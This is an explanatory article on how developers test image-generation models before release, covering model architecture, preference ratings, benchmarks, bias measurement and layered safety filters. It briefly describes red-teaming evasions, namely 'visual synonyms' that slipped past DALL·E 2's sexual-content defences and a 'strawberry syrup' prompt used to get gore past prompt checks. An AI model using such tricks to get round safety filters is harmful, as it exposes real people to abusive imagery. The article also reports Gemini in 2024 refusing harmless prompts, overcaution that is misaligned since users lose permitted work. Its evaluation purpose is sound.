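# Testing image-generation models before release: methods, outside evaluators and disclosure

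## What is tested before an image model is released?

An image model is a generative AI model that produces or edits images from text, other images or both. Examples include ChatGPT Images, Google's Gemini image models, Grok and Black Forest Labs' FLUX family. Before a release, developers check how good the images are, where the model makes mistakes, and how easily someone could use it to make images that break the law or the developer's own rules. The most serious of these include child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes synthetic images, and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent.

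How useful a test result is depends partly on how users access the model. A hosted model is available only through the developer's own service, where the developer can filter requests and images. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and alter.

### How a model makes an image

Diffusion is a common method for generating images. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that guide these steps toward an image that fits the prompt. *Show-o2* (2025), a technical paper on models that both interpret and generate images, describes this pairing of a text encoder with a denoising network as the typical design.

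The main alternative builds image generation into a chat model, which writes by predicting the next token, a fragment of text, from everything before it. Software can also split images into tokens, so the same network can predict a picture piece by piece, much like a sentence. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) also describes hybrids in which a single network handles text and images but generates images by diffusion, and looser combinations in which a model that reads text and images passes its internal representation of the request to a separate diffusion model.

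In March 2025, OpenAI moved from DALL·E 3, an image model that used diffusion, to a token-predicting generator built into its chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the change. (A system card, or model card, is a document in which a developer describes a model or the whole product around it, along with its tests and limits.) The new generator could produce photorealistic pictures, follow detailed instructions and render legible text and diagrams. These abilities are useful, but they also give testers more to look for, such as a readable schematic for a weapon.

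The ability to transform photographs that users upload changes a model's risks more than any gain in picture quality. A model that works from text alone can depict only people whose appearance it learned in training, which may include a film star but not a user's neighbour. An uploaded photograph removes that limit, so anyone whose picture is on the internet becomes a possible target. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that the analysis firm Graphika had found dozens of "undressing" services, which turn photos of clothed people into nude images. Testers therefore need a separate set of attacks for editing. In Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), these include requests to undress a person, to make a person look younger and to splice several people into one figure.

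Filtering is also harder when users can upload images, because a prompt can be harmless on its own but abusive when paired with a particular photograph. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists a joint analysis of the prompt and uploaded image for this reason. For GPT-4o, the company set a blunter restriction on uploads. At launch, users could generate a photorealistic image of a child from a text description, within the general rules, but could not edit an uploaded photorealistic image of a child.

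### Checkpoint, model and product

"The model passed its safety tests" can mean at least three things, and readers of system cards do well to ask which. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. The finished model is the checkpoint that the developer chooses to release. The product is that model plus everything around it: filters on prompts, filters on images, account bans, the chat model that passes requests along. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, draw the same line between a "model" and a "system". (Red teaming is testing by people or programs that deliberately try to get forbidden or harmful output.)

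Results can differ widely depending on whether a developer tests the model alone or the product with its filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company wrote prompts to draw out forbidden pictures and obtained 3,112 images. A grading model judged that 685 of them, or 22.0%, broke OpenAI's policy. The filters caught 658 of those, which left 27, or 0.9% of the total. Under a hypothetical limit of one violating image per hundred such prompts, the same model would exceed the limit by a factor of 22 without the filters and meet it with them.

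The relevant result depends on who runs the model. People using a hosted service get the model with its filters, so the lower figure applies to them. Anyone who downloads open weights can leave the filters off. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with the open-weight model FLUX.2 [dev], and its licence requires users to apply them or review images by hand, but the licence can't technically prevent someone from skipping both.

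Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs of testing at each stage, including early on. Testing a version without safeguards shows the model's baseline abilities early enough for the developer to act on the findings. However, this version is awkward to use and may understate the abilities of the finished model, and later training can make the findings obsolete. A version with all its filters in place is much closer to what users will get, but it may still lack the enforcement used in a live service, such as the detection of repeat offenders. Only testing the live product fully reflects what users get, but the public already has access by then.

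### The usual order of events

Black Forest Labs has described its release process for FLUX.2 in unusual detail, and most of the steps have counterparts at other developers. (FLUX.2 is no longer its newest family: Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026) list FLUX 3.1 Image under 3 December 2026.)

Work on safety starts with the training data. Black Forest Labs removed several categories of sexual material and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that fights online abuse, to remove known CSAM. Removing lawful pornography also helps prevent unlawful images, because a model can combine features that are each lawful into a picture that is not. But filtering has side effects. When OpenAI tried to filter sexual content out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image model, the model produced fewer images of women in general, according to Vox's *A new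 AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022).

The developer then does safety training, which teaches the model not to respond to certain requests with forbidden content. Black Forest Labs did this in several rounds, against attacks using text and uploaded images, and describes the effect as suppressing certain concepts in the model.

The developer's own staff then usually run the first tests. OpenAI examined the raw capabilities of GPT-4o image generation internally and used the results to decide where outside testers should concentrate. Outside testers may know things the staff don't, such as a region's politics, and they have less of a stake in a good result. Developers use their findings to train the model further. Black Forest Labs did this with outside tests of successive checkpoints, then commissioned one more test of the version it proposed to release.

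That last test matters because each further round of training produces a different model, so results from an earlier checkpoint don't strictly apply to the one the public will use. OpenAI similarly says that its figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5 apply only to a fixed set of test prompts and to the configurations of model and safeguards that it evaluated.

The developer still decides whether to release the model. Black Forest Labs cited the final outside test when it approved a hosted version, FLUX.2 Pro, and the open weights of FLUX.2 [dev]. The developer usually publishes a card around the time of release and watches for misuse afterwards. Black Forest Labs says it asks websites to take down abusive services built on its models and may ban offenders from its own service.

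### Why a hosted model can be corrected and an open one cannot be recalled

The developer of a hosted model controls the only copy that users can reach. If a weakness turns up, the developer can tighten a filter, close an account, replace the model or withdraw the service, and the change applies to all later requests. The fix need not involve retraining. In 2022 OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without giving race or gender, to make the results more varied. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes this as a system-level change. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Such fixes do not affect images that people have already saved.

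The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but the old one still works on other people's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible, and Black Forest Labs concedes that nobody can fully withdraw all copies of a model after a flaw is found.

Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model trained on data from a collection in which Stanford researchers later found hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and called the step a "planned deprecation", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Hugging Face users had downloaded it more than six million times in the preceding month. IEEE Spectrum's contributors found it still available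 on Civitai, another sharing site, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

Removing a model can prompt users to copy it elsewhere. When Civitai announced a ban on models made to depict particular real people, its users organised an archive and uploaded the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model and undo its safety training, so testing the model as published covers only part of what people will do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities for open-weight models. This is a demanding standard, and Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its outside evaluation of FLUX.2 could not directly measure resistance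 to such changes.

### Capability, limitation and residual risk

A capability is something the model can do, whether or not the developer wants users to do it, and a limitation is something it does badly or unreliably. For example, GPT-4o's generator has the capability to draw a convincing doctor, but OpenAI also found a limitation: it favoured men when a prompt described a person without specifying gender. A limitation sometimes protects people. A model that cannot draw a believable face is a poor tool for faking photographs of politicians, but that protection disappears when the next version draws better. OpenAI named heightened realism as a new safety challenge for Images 2.0 for this reason.

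Residual risk, a term from general risk management, is the risk that remains after all safeguards have been applied. Documenting it helps companies weigh the risks of offering a product and informs users of the harm it might do, according to lmodel's *ResidualRisk*, an unofficial restatement of the AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. A test's failure rate alone is not enough to determine residual risk. The 27 images that got past the filters for Images 2.0 show that the safeguards have gaps, but the risk also depends on how many people try to get past them, how persistently they try, and what one successful image does to the person in it.

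### Where the practice came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every trained model. The proposal responded to serious errors in commercial systems that had come to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face. Each card would state the model's intended uses, which uses were out of scope, how the developer had tested it and how results differed between groups of people, such as those defined by a combination of age and skin type. The two sample cards covered a smile detector and a toxic comment detector, neither of which generates content. The proposal deals more with unintended errors than with deliberate misuse.

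In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2. Red teamers found that "visual synonyms", roughly prompts for things that look like the forbidden content without naming it, got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. The outside researchers also recommended giving the model only to trusted users at first. OpenAI agreed and began with about 400 people, including employees, board members, academics and artists, for non-commercial use only. It published a document headed "Risks and Limitations" that showed the model's stereotyped pictures of lawyers and flight attendants.

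The DALL·E 2 research preview also served as a test. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. Automated or other checks had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. That is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The rate is low, but it comes from a hand-picked group of users and excludes any violations that were not flagged. OpenAI then admitted up to 1,000 new users a week and opened a wider beta in July.

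Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, defended the limited release to Vox by saying that much about real use is unpredictable. Vox's reporter was not fully persuaded, since many of the problems were already known. Brundage also said that some researchers were eager to publish because competitors were catching up. OpenAI later staged a release again with its video model Sora 2, which it opened through limited invitations and, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, with restrictions on uploading images that show photorealistic people.

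## How do developers measure what an image model can do and where it fails?

Developers mostly evaluate image models by showing people two pictures and asking which is better, because a prompt such as "a red bicycle in the rain" has no single correct answer. This works well for finding out which model people prefer to use, but separate tests are needed to measure how often a model misspells a word, puts the lamp on the wrong side of the bed or draws every doctor as a man.

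### How votes become ratings

*Image Generators in the Arena* describes the voting behind a public ranking run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm picks two models at random, gives both the same prompt and shows a visitor the prompt and the two images. The visitor chooses the image that better reflects the prompt. The vote is blind, so a model's reputation can't influence the choice.

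The firm turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. On the standard scale, if d is model A's rating minus model B's, the share of comparisons that A should win is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model's expected share of wins is 50% against an equally rated opponent, 64% against one rated 100 points lower, and about 91% against one rated 400 points lower. In the chess version, the winner of each contest gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the winner's expected share before the contest and K sets the size of the step. With K at 32, a win between equals moves each rating by 16 points, while a win over an opponent rated 400 points higher moves each by 29. Statisticians can also use all the votes at once to find the set of ratings that makes those votes most probable. This method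 suits image models better because a fixed model, unlike a chess player, does not improve between games.

Either way, the arithmetic assumes that every model can be placed on a single scale from worse to better. But a model may win on portraits and lose on posters, so its rating depends on how many poster prompts the testers include.

### What a 26-point lead means

*Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's February model card for the generator also known as Nano Banana 2, reports an overall preference rating of 1073 ± 5 for the model and 1047 ± 5 for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5. On the standard Elo scale, a model with a 26-point lead would win about 54% of comparisons.

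That percentage rests on an assumed Elo scale, because the card does not state one. The public votes in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* allow a rough check. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image led its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, by 131 points in Google's card and by 138 in the public ranking in late September 2026. Its lead over ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite was 145 points in the card and 115 in the public ranking. Different people judged different prompts, so the gaps should not match exactly, but they are close enough to suggest that Google's scale is about the same as the public one.

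The card does not define its margins either. If they are 95% intervals and the two errors are independent, the lead is 26 points, give or take 7, which means winning 53% to 55% of the time. The lead is therefore probably real for these prompts and raters, but small. Someone who tried both models on twenty prompts would prefer Google's image about eleven times on average.

The gap in visual quality is much larger. Google's model scored 1129 against 975 for OpenAI's, which on the same scale means winning about 71% of comparisons. Both ratings come from GenAI-Bench, a public set of prompts. Google's images won overall only slightly more than half the time, so people must have preferred OpenAI's images for something other than looks. The most likely reason is that they followed the prompt more closely, though Google published no separate rating for that.

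Another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro), scores 68 points higher than GPT-Image 1.5 on visual quality but 26 points lower on overall preference. A company could therefore advertise either model as the better one by choosing which rating to cite.

Rare failures also barely change preference ratings. Suppose two models are evenly matched, except that one ruins 1% of its images so badly that it loses every comparison involving them. Its share of wins falls from 50% to 49.5%, which lowers its rating by about 3.5 points. That drop is within the ±5 in Google's card, so a reader could not tell the models apart by their ratings. But a user who made a thousand product photographs with the weaker model would get about ten ruined ones.

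Ratings are not comparable across model cards. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 996 in general editing in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), 913 in the February 2026 card and 893 in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), published in June. Its rating most likely fell because the models it was compared with improved, since each rating is relative to the other models in the test. The gap between two models varies less than their individual ratings. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 131, 138 and 161 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in general editing in the three cards.

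### What the public rankings add

A developer that runs its own comparison chooses the prompts, the raters and the competing models. In public rankings, others make most of those choices, and here the rankings roughly support Google's results. In the September copy of Artificial Analysis' ranking, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image led GPT Image 1.5 by 19 points, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons. On Arena, another site that ranks models by public votes, the lead was 32 points, or 55% of comparisons, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*.

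By September, neither model was near the top. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with a score of 1195, and the related Flare model scored 1189, with overlapping margins of 9 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image came sixth. Google then announced Nano Banana 3 on 8 December 2026. In *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, Alessio and Segaran (2026) call it the company's most precise image model.

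The best-rated open-weight model in September was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, at 1035. On the standard scale, the leader would beat it in about 72% of comparisons. Many users might still accept weaker images for the freedom to run and alter the model themselves, but the ranking doesn't measure how much they value that freedom. The votes also don't account for price. A thousand images from GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst cost about $211 at the tested setting, while a thousand from Meta's Muse Image, rated 83 points lower, cost $10.

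The rankings are less stable than their margins suggest. In a copy of Artificial Analysis' ranking from around mid-2026, GPT Image 1.5 was ten points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which later overtook it. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, then a new model, was level with GPT Image 1.5 at 1265. By late September, it had dropped to 28th place, 85 points behind GPT Image 1.5. Scores fell for every model that appears in both copies, but a uniform fall would have kept the two models level. New votes, different prompts or a change in the calculation could each explain HiDream's larger drop. A place in the top three during a model's first weeks is therefore weak evidence of where it will settle.

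Developers still advertise their places in these rankings. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 79 points over the previous version, which means the new version would win about 61% of comparisons between the two. In Artificial Analysis' ranking, the gap was 45 points, or a win rate of about 56%. Someone who read only the announcement would see only the larger gain. Using rankings to sell models also gives developers a reason to train for whatever wins quick votes, such as dramatic light and smooth skin, whether or not it helps people who use the models for work.

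### Does the picture match the prompt?

People can vote on which of two images is better, but both may fail to match the prompt. Testers use software to check whether an image contains what the user asked for.

The older kind of check uses an object detector, a program that finds objects in a picture, names them and draws a box around each. Given the prompt "three red apples to the left of a white cup", the program counts the boxes labelled "apple", classifies the colour inside each box, and compares the boxes' positions to check that the apples are to the left of the cup. An image passes only if it meets every condition, and the model's score is the share of images that pass. GenEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind, tests single objects, pairs of objects, counts, colours, positions and whether each colour is on the right object.

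When an object detector checks the images, a failure has a definite meaning, such as the wrong number of apples. But a detector can only check objects it has been trained to recognise, and it makes mistakes when objects overlap. For a prompt such as "a tired nurse handing a letter to an old friend", it can't judge whether the image shows the tiredness, the handing or the friendship. Each generation of models also does better on short prompts about apples and cups. Once most models score near the top, the benchmark can no longer separate them, and users can learn little from a high score about how a model handles paragraph-long prompts.

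Newer methods use question-answering graders. A language model breaks the prompt into questions with known answers, such as "Are there apples?", "How many?" and "Is the cup white?" A second model, which can read images, answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match the known ones. A simpler variant puts the whole prompt into one question, roughly "Does this image show three red apples to the left of a white cup?", and the score is the probability the grader gives to "yes".

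These graders can handle almost any prompt, including the one about the nurse, but the score then reflects the grader's errors as well as the image model's. A grader that miscounts objects will pass bad images and fail good ones. If a developer uses one of its own models to grade another, the two may share weaknesses because they may have learned from similar data. Testers can estimate the grader's errors by having people grade a sample of the same images, but good average agreement may hide poor agreement on the hard cases, such as telling left from right.

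A benchmark's score also depends on how it combines its checks. Suppose a prompt has ten requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently. The average score across requirements is 95%, but only about 60% of images meet all ten, and that is the relevant figure for a designer who needs the whole brief fulfilled.

According to Google's February card, Google DeepMind used an automated grader, which it calls an "AutoRater", to assess factuality and the variety of styles in non-photographic images. The card's result tables contain only ratings from human comparisons.

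### Text, facts and edits

Of the abilities testers measure, writing readable text has the clearest right answer. If the prompt asks for a sign with the word "RESTAURANT", a tester can run text-recognition software on the image and count the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the result. "RESTUARANT" has two wrong letters out of ten, an error rate of 20%. This method doesn't catch correctly spelled lettering that is ugly or in the wrong place, and the software sometimes reads a misspelled word as the intended one.

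Small error rates add up over longer text. A model that gets 99% of characters right will produce a flawless 200-character paragraph only about 13% of the time, if its errors are independent. The same model can therefore render a shop sign correctly but still make mistakes in most leaflets.

Google measures text rendering by preference instead. In Google DeepMind's November 2025 model card, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1198 ± 18 for text rendering and GPT-Image 1 scored 1150 ± 14, which would mean Google's model won about 57% of comparisons between the two. These scores don't show how many of the images contained a spelling mistake.

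Infographics are harder to judge because a rater has to know the facts. Raters may well prefer a chart with attractive type and a wrong date to a plain one that is correct. In its category for factual infographics, Google DeepMind rated Gemini 3.1 Flash Image at 1074 ± 12 by itself and 1114 ± 14 when it could reason before drawing and search the web for text and images. The same additions gained only 6 points on overall preference, well within the margins of error, so they help mainly where facts matter. The higher infographic score doesn't apply to users whose app calls the model without search.

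For that February card, Google also asked experts to rate images one at a time on educational tasks and on part of GenExam, a public benchmark of exam-style drawing problems. Unlike comparisons between images, these ratings can be used to count wrong diagrams, but Google left the results out of the card.

A model that edits images has to make the change the user asked for and leave everything else alone. A model that turns a jacket green but also reshapes the wearer's nose has done only the first. Testers can check for unwanted changes by comparing pixels outside the edited area, or by running face-matching software on the person before and after. However, pixel comparison can penalize changes that should happen, such as new shadows across the room when a lamp is added, and face-matching software can report a match even when someone close to the person would not recognize them.

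Google has people compare whole edits and splits the results by task, which is useful because a model's skill at generating images from text is a poor guide to its skill at editing. Google DeepMind's June 2026 card compares the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image with Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Without extra reasoning, Flash-Lite was 25 points behind on general text-to-image generation, which means people preferred Flash Image's picture about 54% of the time. The gap was 108 points (65%) in general editing and 139 points (69%) in editing text within an image.

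In that card, Google included comparisons that it lost. A rival listed as "GPT 2 Response API Low", apparently OpenAI's GPT Image 2 at its low-quality setting, scored 1122 in general text-to-image generation, 42 points above Google's best entry.

People usually edit an image more than once, and each new version becomes the input for the next request, so a face that changes slightly at every step may be unrecognisable after six. Google calls its test of such sequences "multi-turn". In the November card, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1186 ± 19 in this category and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 1045 ± 24. For the June card, Google says it collected win rates on both fixed and open-ended conversations, but the tables have no row for them.

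Developers also need to know whether a new model is worse than the old one at anything people already use it for. Google checks this with "regression sets" built from popular uses it has observed on earlier models. These sets protect existing users better than a new benchmark would, but because they consist of common uses, a failure in a less common one may go unnoticed until somebody complains.

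### Limitations that developers list without measuring

All three Google cards list known limitations, including blurry small text, trouble with long paragraphs, and characters who change between the input photograph and the output. Edits based on a user's doodle may follow only some of the instructions and leave the doodle's ink visible. The model infrequently pastes part of the input image into the result instead of editing it. It occasionally confuses left and right, and its world knowledge, 3D reasoning and factual accuracy remain limited.

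These warnings are candid and useful, but they use words such as "infrequent" and "occasional" instead of numbers. A photo editor who processes 5,000 pictures a week needs to know whether "infrequent" means five bad results or two hundred.

Some of the weaknesses have a related rating elsewhere in the cards. Google rates character editing in all three cards and doodle editing in two. These ratings show which model's doodle edits people prefer, but not how often the edits fail, and even the top-rated model may still leave ink on a third of its pictures. The cards contain no measurement of left-right confusion or copied input. Left-right confusion would be easy to measure, since detector-based benchmarks check position.

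The list is also identical in November 2025, February 2026 and June 2026. It covers both a top-of-the-range model and a cheap one that loses to a larger model in the same family in about 69% of text-editing comparisons. Readers therefore can't use the list to choose between the two models or to tell whether a weakness has shrunk from one release to the next.

On its public product page for Nano Banana Pro, Google DeepMind warns that the model can render small faces poorly and misspell words, may get facts wrong in infographics, and may produce unnatural results when it blends images or turns day into night. The company tells users to verify any output based on data. That instruction is more useful than a rating of 1102 to someone making a chart for work, but it shifts the job of finding errors from the developer to the user.

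### Who appears when the prompt does not specify

Side-by-side votes don't reveal biases such as a model's tendency to depict doctors as men. A voter who sees one convincing picture of a doctor has no reason to object that the doctor is a man. Testers can find the bias only by running the same prompt many times and counting how many of the doctors are men.

For its March 2025 addendum, OpenAI tested how GPT-4o's image generator varies the gender, race and skin tone of the people it depicts. Some prompts left a person's appearance open, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and others asked for groups, such as three construction workers. Software then sorted the people in the images by these traits, and OpenAI reports three measures from the test.

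The class distribution is the share of each category across all the images, for example 79% men and 21% women.

The frequency of heterogeneous outputs is the share of prompts that produce more than one value of an attribute across 20 images. The prompt "a doctor" counts as varied if it gives 19 men and one woman, but not if it gives 20 men.

The last measure, which OpenAI calls skew, is Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory that describes how evenly a distribution is spread. For k categories with shares p₁ to pₖ, the version that runs from 0 to 1 is

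H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

The "skew" score is 0 when every image falls into one category and 1 when all categories are equally common. Despite the name, a higher score means a more even spread.

For prompts about a single person, the results were as follows.

| Attribute | Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Share of men | 86% | 79% |
| Gender | Prompts with varied results | 35% | 46% |
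| Gender | Entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Race | Share classified as white | 90% | 67% |
| Race | Prompts with varied results | 52% | 85% |
| Race | Entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Skin tone | Share classified as light | 90% | 59% |
| Skin tone | Prompts with varied results | 61% | 96% |
| Skin tone | Entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o did better than DALL·E 3 on every measure, but improved least on gender. For more than half of the single-person prompts, all 20 images showed the same gender. Images of groups were much more balanced, with 56% men and an entropy of 0.95.

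A 79 to 21 split has an entropy of 0.74, well above the reported gender entropy of 0.27. The lower figure would make sense if OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. A model that always draws builders as men and nurses as women could produce equal numbers of men and women overall and still have an entropy of 0 for every prompt. On that reading, GPT-4o's images were far more unbalanced within individual prompts than in total. An entropy of 0.27 is close to what a single prompt would score with 19 images of one gender and one of the other.

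The measure of varied results can overstate the variety a user sees, which OpenAI partly acknowledges by noting that more samples give better scores. If a prompt yields a woman 5% of the time, the chance of getting at least one woman, and so counting as varied, is 64% in 20 images and 99% in 100, but a user who makes one picture has a 95% chance of getting a man.

The summary numbers don't show which groups appeared more often. Among images of one person, the share classified as Black rose from 0% with DALL·E 3 to 19% with GPT-4o, while the East Asian share fell from 7% to 2%. For both models, the shares classified as Southeast Asian or as having very dark skin rounded to 0%. OpenAI does not claim that any particular balance is correct, so the developer has to decide how much variety is enough, and users in different countries could react differently to the same overall result.

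### Gemini in February 2024

An image model can put too much variety into the people it draws. In February 2024, Google added image generation to the Gemini app. Within about three weeks, users were sharing Gemini pictures showing Nazi-era German soldiers and American founding fathers as people of various races. Some users also found that Gemini refused to draw white people when asked. Google suspended the generation of images of people.

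Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who then ran the product, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return only one ethnic group, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time the model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts as if they were sensitive. Google promised extensive testing before it switched the feature back on, and began to restore it for some paying users in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3.

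A test that measured only diversity would have counted diverse images of the founding fathers as a success. Developers can avoid this by checking both that images vary when a prompt leaves people's appearance open and that they are accurate when history or context determines it. OpenAI's 2025 addendum includes a test of accuracy, with prompts such as "The founding fathers". The score is the share of images in which people's attributes match the expected ones. OpenAI reports 92% for DALL·E 3 and 97% for GPT-4o, and considers the test nearly saturated, with little room for scores to rise. Explicit requests for historically inaccurate figures don't count, because OpenAI wants the model to fulfil them.

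That test depends on its designers anticipating which prompts will cause errors. It includes the founding fathers, probably partly because of the 2024 controversy over Gemini's images of them. A score of 97% on known problem prompts is reassuring about those prompts, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would depict a medieval Korean court or a Victorian mill town, unless the testers included them.

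### Newer models still have a default person

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 as an outside evaluator. The study used four nearly synonymous prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on each model and used face-analysis software to classify the people in the resulting 3,200 images.

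The software classified 95.9% of the people Gemini drew and 96.9% of those GPT Image drew as white. It classified no one in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian. Gemini drew mostly women (93.7%) and GPT Image mostly men (70.6%), so a single industry-wide correction, such as "add more women", would have made one of the models worse.

The gender balance of GPT Image's pictures also changed sharply with wording that most people would treat as interchangeable. "A human being" produced 99.2% men, while "someone" produced 72.5% women. Because the skew differs so much between prompts, the overall score depends on how it is averaged. Pooling all of GPT Image's pictures gives a gender entropy of 0.87, which looks fairly balanced. Calculating entropy for each prompt and then averaging, as OpenAI seems to have done, gives 0.57.

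These results don't show that OpenAI's models have become worse since the company reported 67% for GPT-4o, because the tests differed. OpenAI used many prompts, including occupations, while Balestri used only four, and the classifying software may also differ. Balestri also reached the models through developer interfaces, whereas a ChatGPT user's request first passes through a chat model, which may add details to it. The study therefore describes what an app builder gets by default more reliably than what a ChatGPT user sees.

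The classifier is the study's weakest part. It sorts people into only two genders and has to assign a race to people who don't exist. Balestri treats its labels as consistent proxies, not as the truth, and also measured skin colour separately, after correcting for the lighting. On that measure, Gemini's people were noticeably darker on average than GPT Image's, even though the classifier labelled nearly the same share of them white. Make-up may explain part of the difference, because Gemini drew mostly women and the models often gave women blush, which changes the measured colour of the cheeks. Even so, such errors would have to be enormous for the 96% figure to have come from anything like a varied population.

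Both models have had successors since the study, and its percentages may not apply to the newer models. Google says on its product page that it evaluates representation, but its three image-model cards contain no diversity figures. Users therefore cannot tell from the cards whether Google's newer models still depict the same kind of person by default.

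## How do developers measure whether safeguards stop harmful images?

Developers test safeguards (the filters, refusals and safety training meant to prevent harmful images) by trying to defeat them. They write adversarial prompts, which are requests designed to get a forbidden image out of the model, and count the resulting images that break the developer's policy or the law. Human labelers or a grading model classify the images. The usual measure of a safeguard is recall, the share of violating images that it catches.

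### Where the filters sit

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes checks before and after an image is generated. Before a request reaches the image model, classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) check it for policy violations, and the system refuses any request they flag. If a request gets through, a separate safety model checks all the text and images supplied to the image tool. It then checks the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

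Checks on prompts and checks on pictures miss different things. A user who wants gore can ask for "strawberry syrup" on a white shirt, which may pass as a harmless prompt, but a check on the picture can flag the syrup because it looks like blood. A picture of a politician at a lectern looks ordinary, and only the prompt may show that the user wants fake evidence of a speech. Prompt checks also save computing time, because they stop a request before the system starts drawing.

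### What happened to the 685 violating images

To measure each layer separately, OpenAI generated the images and then worked out which ones each layer would have caught. Each image's grade was the consensus of ten judgements by the grading model. OpenAI tested both the standard "instant" mode and "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before generating an image.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
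|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0% of all images) | 464 (6.7% of all images) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3% of violating images) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe or blocked | 3,085 (99.1% of all images) | 6,886 (99.2% of all images) |

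In instant mode, the image layer caught 598 images and the prompt layer caught 529. Of the 658 images that at least one layer caught, both caught 469, the image layer alone caught 129, and the prompt layer alone caught 60.

Without the prompt layer, 87 violating images would have reached users instead of 27, and without the image layer, 156 would have.

The layers also share some weaknesses. If their misses were unrelated, about 20 violating images, or 2.9% (12.7% × 22.8%), would have got past both, but 27 did. The prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the image layer caught, but only 69% of those the image layer missed. Some requests are apparently hard for both, so a developer can't estimate the whole system's recall by multiplying the layers' miss rates.

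### Why recall fell in thinking mode

Thinking mode looks much worse on recall, at 87.5% against 96.1%, yet almost the same share of its images were safe or blocked. Recall counts only the violating images, so it ignores how many of them the model made in the first place. The share of all images that violate policy and reach the user is

unsafe share = share of images that violate × (1 − recall)

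For instant mode, this is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.87%. For thinking mode, it is 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.84%.

OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violating images to the thinking model's training, which teaches it to turn a harmful request into a safe one and draw that instead. For every 10,000 images made from these prompts, instant mode would produce about 2,201 violating ones, of which the filters would miss 87. Thinking mode would produce about 668, roughly 1,530 fewer, but the filters would miss 84 of them, only three fewer than in instant mode.

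The most likely explanation is that the thinking model learned to avoid blatant violations, which the filters would have caught anyway, while subtle ones remained. The prompt layer's recall fell furthest, from 77.2% to 47.8%, as one would expect if the remaining prompts were well disguised. On this test, the training barely improved what users would have seen, but it still reduces the damage if a filter breaks or someone gets around it.

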